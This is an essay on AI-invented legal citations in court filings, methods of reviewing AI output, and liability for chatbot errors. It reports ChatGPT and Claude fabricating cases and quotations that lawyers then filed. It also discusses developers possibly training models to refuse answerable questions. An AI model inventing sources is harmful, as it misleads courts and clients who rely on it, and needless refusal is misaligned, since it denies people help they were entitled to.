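In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She told the court she had known that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent cases. She had also known that other partners would review her work, but the errors still got through.

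The firm's lawyers did review the filing, but the lead lawyer said he hadn't thought checking the cases was part of his final review. The opposing lawyers then found that an important case did not exist. When the lead lawyer argued that this was only one of 58 cases cited, the opposing lawyers looked further and found 14 instances in which a cited case did not support the firm's claims. They also found invented material in two earlier filings.

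The firm's policy already required lawyers to check AI output meticulously, and several of its roughly 440 lawyers, including the partner, had published articles about the risk. Even so, nobody seems to have made sure that a particular person opened the 58 cases. The judge considered the firm's conduct after the discovery most serious, because it had not disclosed the full extent of the errors, so the $60,000 is a poor guide to what a court would charge for an invented case alone.

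A law clerk in Louisiana caught invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude, The Straits Times reported. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. In May 2026 the judge found that seven quotations in the filing were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

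The clerk had checked a draft that the lawyer never filed. Claude rewrote that draft, and the new version needed its own check, especially after false quotations were found in the first.

### Four ways to review a document

The lead lawyer in Illinois could have reviewed the 58 citations in several ways. Suppose one is false, and a reviewer who opens its source notices the problem 90% of the time. Suppose also that each check takes five minutes, roughly the pace of Fan and colleagues' two students, and that a program that marks doubtful citations flags 80% of false ones and 5% of good ones.

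| Review | Sources opened | Time | Chance of catching the false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks every source | 58 | 4 h 50 min | 90% |
| Two people each check every source | 116 | 9 h 40 min | 99% |
| One person checks a random ten | 10 | 50 min | 16% |
| One person checks the marked citations | about 4 | about 18 min | 72% |

**Sampling** will probably miss a single error, as it would in an audit of chat logs, but it can show that a whole document is unreliable. If 14 of the 58 citations were bad, a random sample of ten would include at least one bad one 95% of the time, and the reviewer could then check the rest. Sampling isn't enough for a lawyer who signs a brief, because every citation needs to be right.

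**A second reviewer** raises the figure to 99% only if the two people make independent mistakes. In Illinois, the partner expected her colleagues to catch problems, and the lead lawyer left the cases to others. A second person who reads the brief without opening the sources adds little, because an invented case can look exactly like a real one. Having the second reviewer read each source before seeing what the brief claims about it would probably help, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often changed their minds when a source seemed to support CORA.

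**Marking uncertain claims** saves the most time, and a 2026 trial supports it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each suggestion, based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but it had also seen ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, so the traffic light may not account for the whole difference.

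Marks can also put people off good advice. In the experiment with logic questions, people rejected 62% of bad advice when uncertain words were highlighted in red, up from 44% without highlighting. They also used less of the good advice, 52% instead of 66%, although chance could explain that drop. Reviewers may also stop checking anything unmarked. If all three rating models share a misconception, for example, the traffic light will be green for a false answer.

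For a court filing, checking every source is the only one of these methods I would trust on its own. Marks could still help the reviewer decide which sources to read most carefully.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

If ChatGPT saves a lawyer three hours of drafting and each citation takes five minutes to check, checking more than 36 citations takes longer than the time saved. But a careful lawyer who drafts a brief without AI also reads the cases, so some of that checking is work the lawyer would have done anyway.

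The medical trials suggest that the time savings can be small even before anyone adds a thorough check. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model spent 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, while doctors without one spent 565 seconds and scored 74%. Chance could explain both differences. In a later trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

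A firm can estimate whether checking citations is worth the cost. If a check takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $25. If 1% of citations are false and a check catches 90% of those, the firm spends about $2,800 for each false citation it catches, slightly less than the median fine of $3,000. Many false citations never lead to a fine, but when one does, the firm can also lose a client or the case. The same check would not be worth the cost for a list of ideas that nobody will publish.

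Spending longer on an answer doesn't guarantee better judgement, either. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested advice that implied an answer without stating it. On the estimation task, this nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, but did not improve their overall use of the advice.

### Who has to check?

Courts have mostly held the professional responsible. According to Blanchard and colleagues, judges treat invented citations as a professional's failure to verify, not as a tool's excusable error. This makes sense for lawyers, who sign the filing, know its purpose and can look up every case. They have a duty to check the citations even when they sign someone else's work. In a Mississippi case reported by The Straits Times, a judge warned local lawyers against acting as a "rubberstamp", fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred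 two of them from her district's courts for two years.

The argument against holding professionals solely responsible for checking is that their employers decide how much time they have to do it. A doctor with a few minutes per patient can't open every source. The Illinois court fined the firm five times as much as the lawyer, so it evidently held the employer responsible too.

The case for holding a company responsible for a chatbot's errors is stronger when the chatbot answers its customers directly. The company chooses the model, the documents it searches and the checks on its answers, while customers often have no way to verify what they're told. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement. Companies can also decide which questions a chatbot answers, even if they didn't train the model and can't remove its errors.

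Regulators have also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell users when they are interacting with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. These rules help people recognise an AI answer, but they don't require anyone to check that the answer is true.

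Developers have the strongest case for being left out of a dispute over a particular document, because they don't know who will use an answer or for what. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist checked the answer and never published it. The court also relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. Such warnings can therefore protect a developer in court even if they do little to change what users do.

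On the other hand, only developers can change how a model is trained, and one improvement reaches every user. They also know more than anyone about where their models fail. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which may help people sue a developer if a defective system injures them, though it doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Liability for every false answer would give developers a strong reason to train models to decline difficult questions, including many they could have answered correctly. A narrower duty to publish error rates by subject would avoid much of that problem and help professionals decide what to check first.
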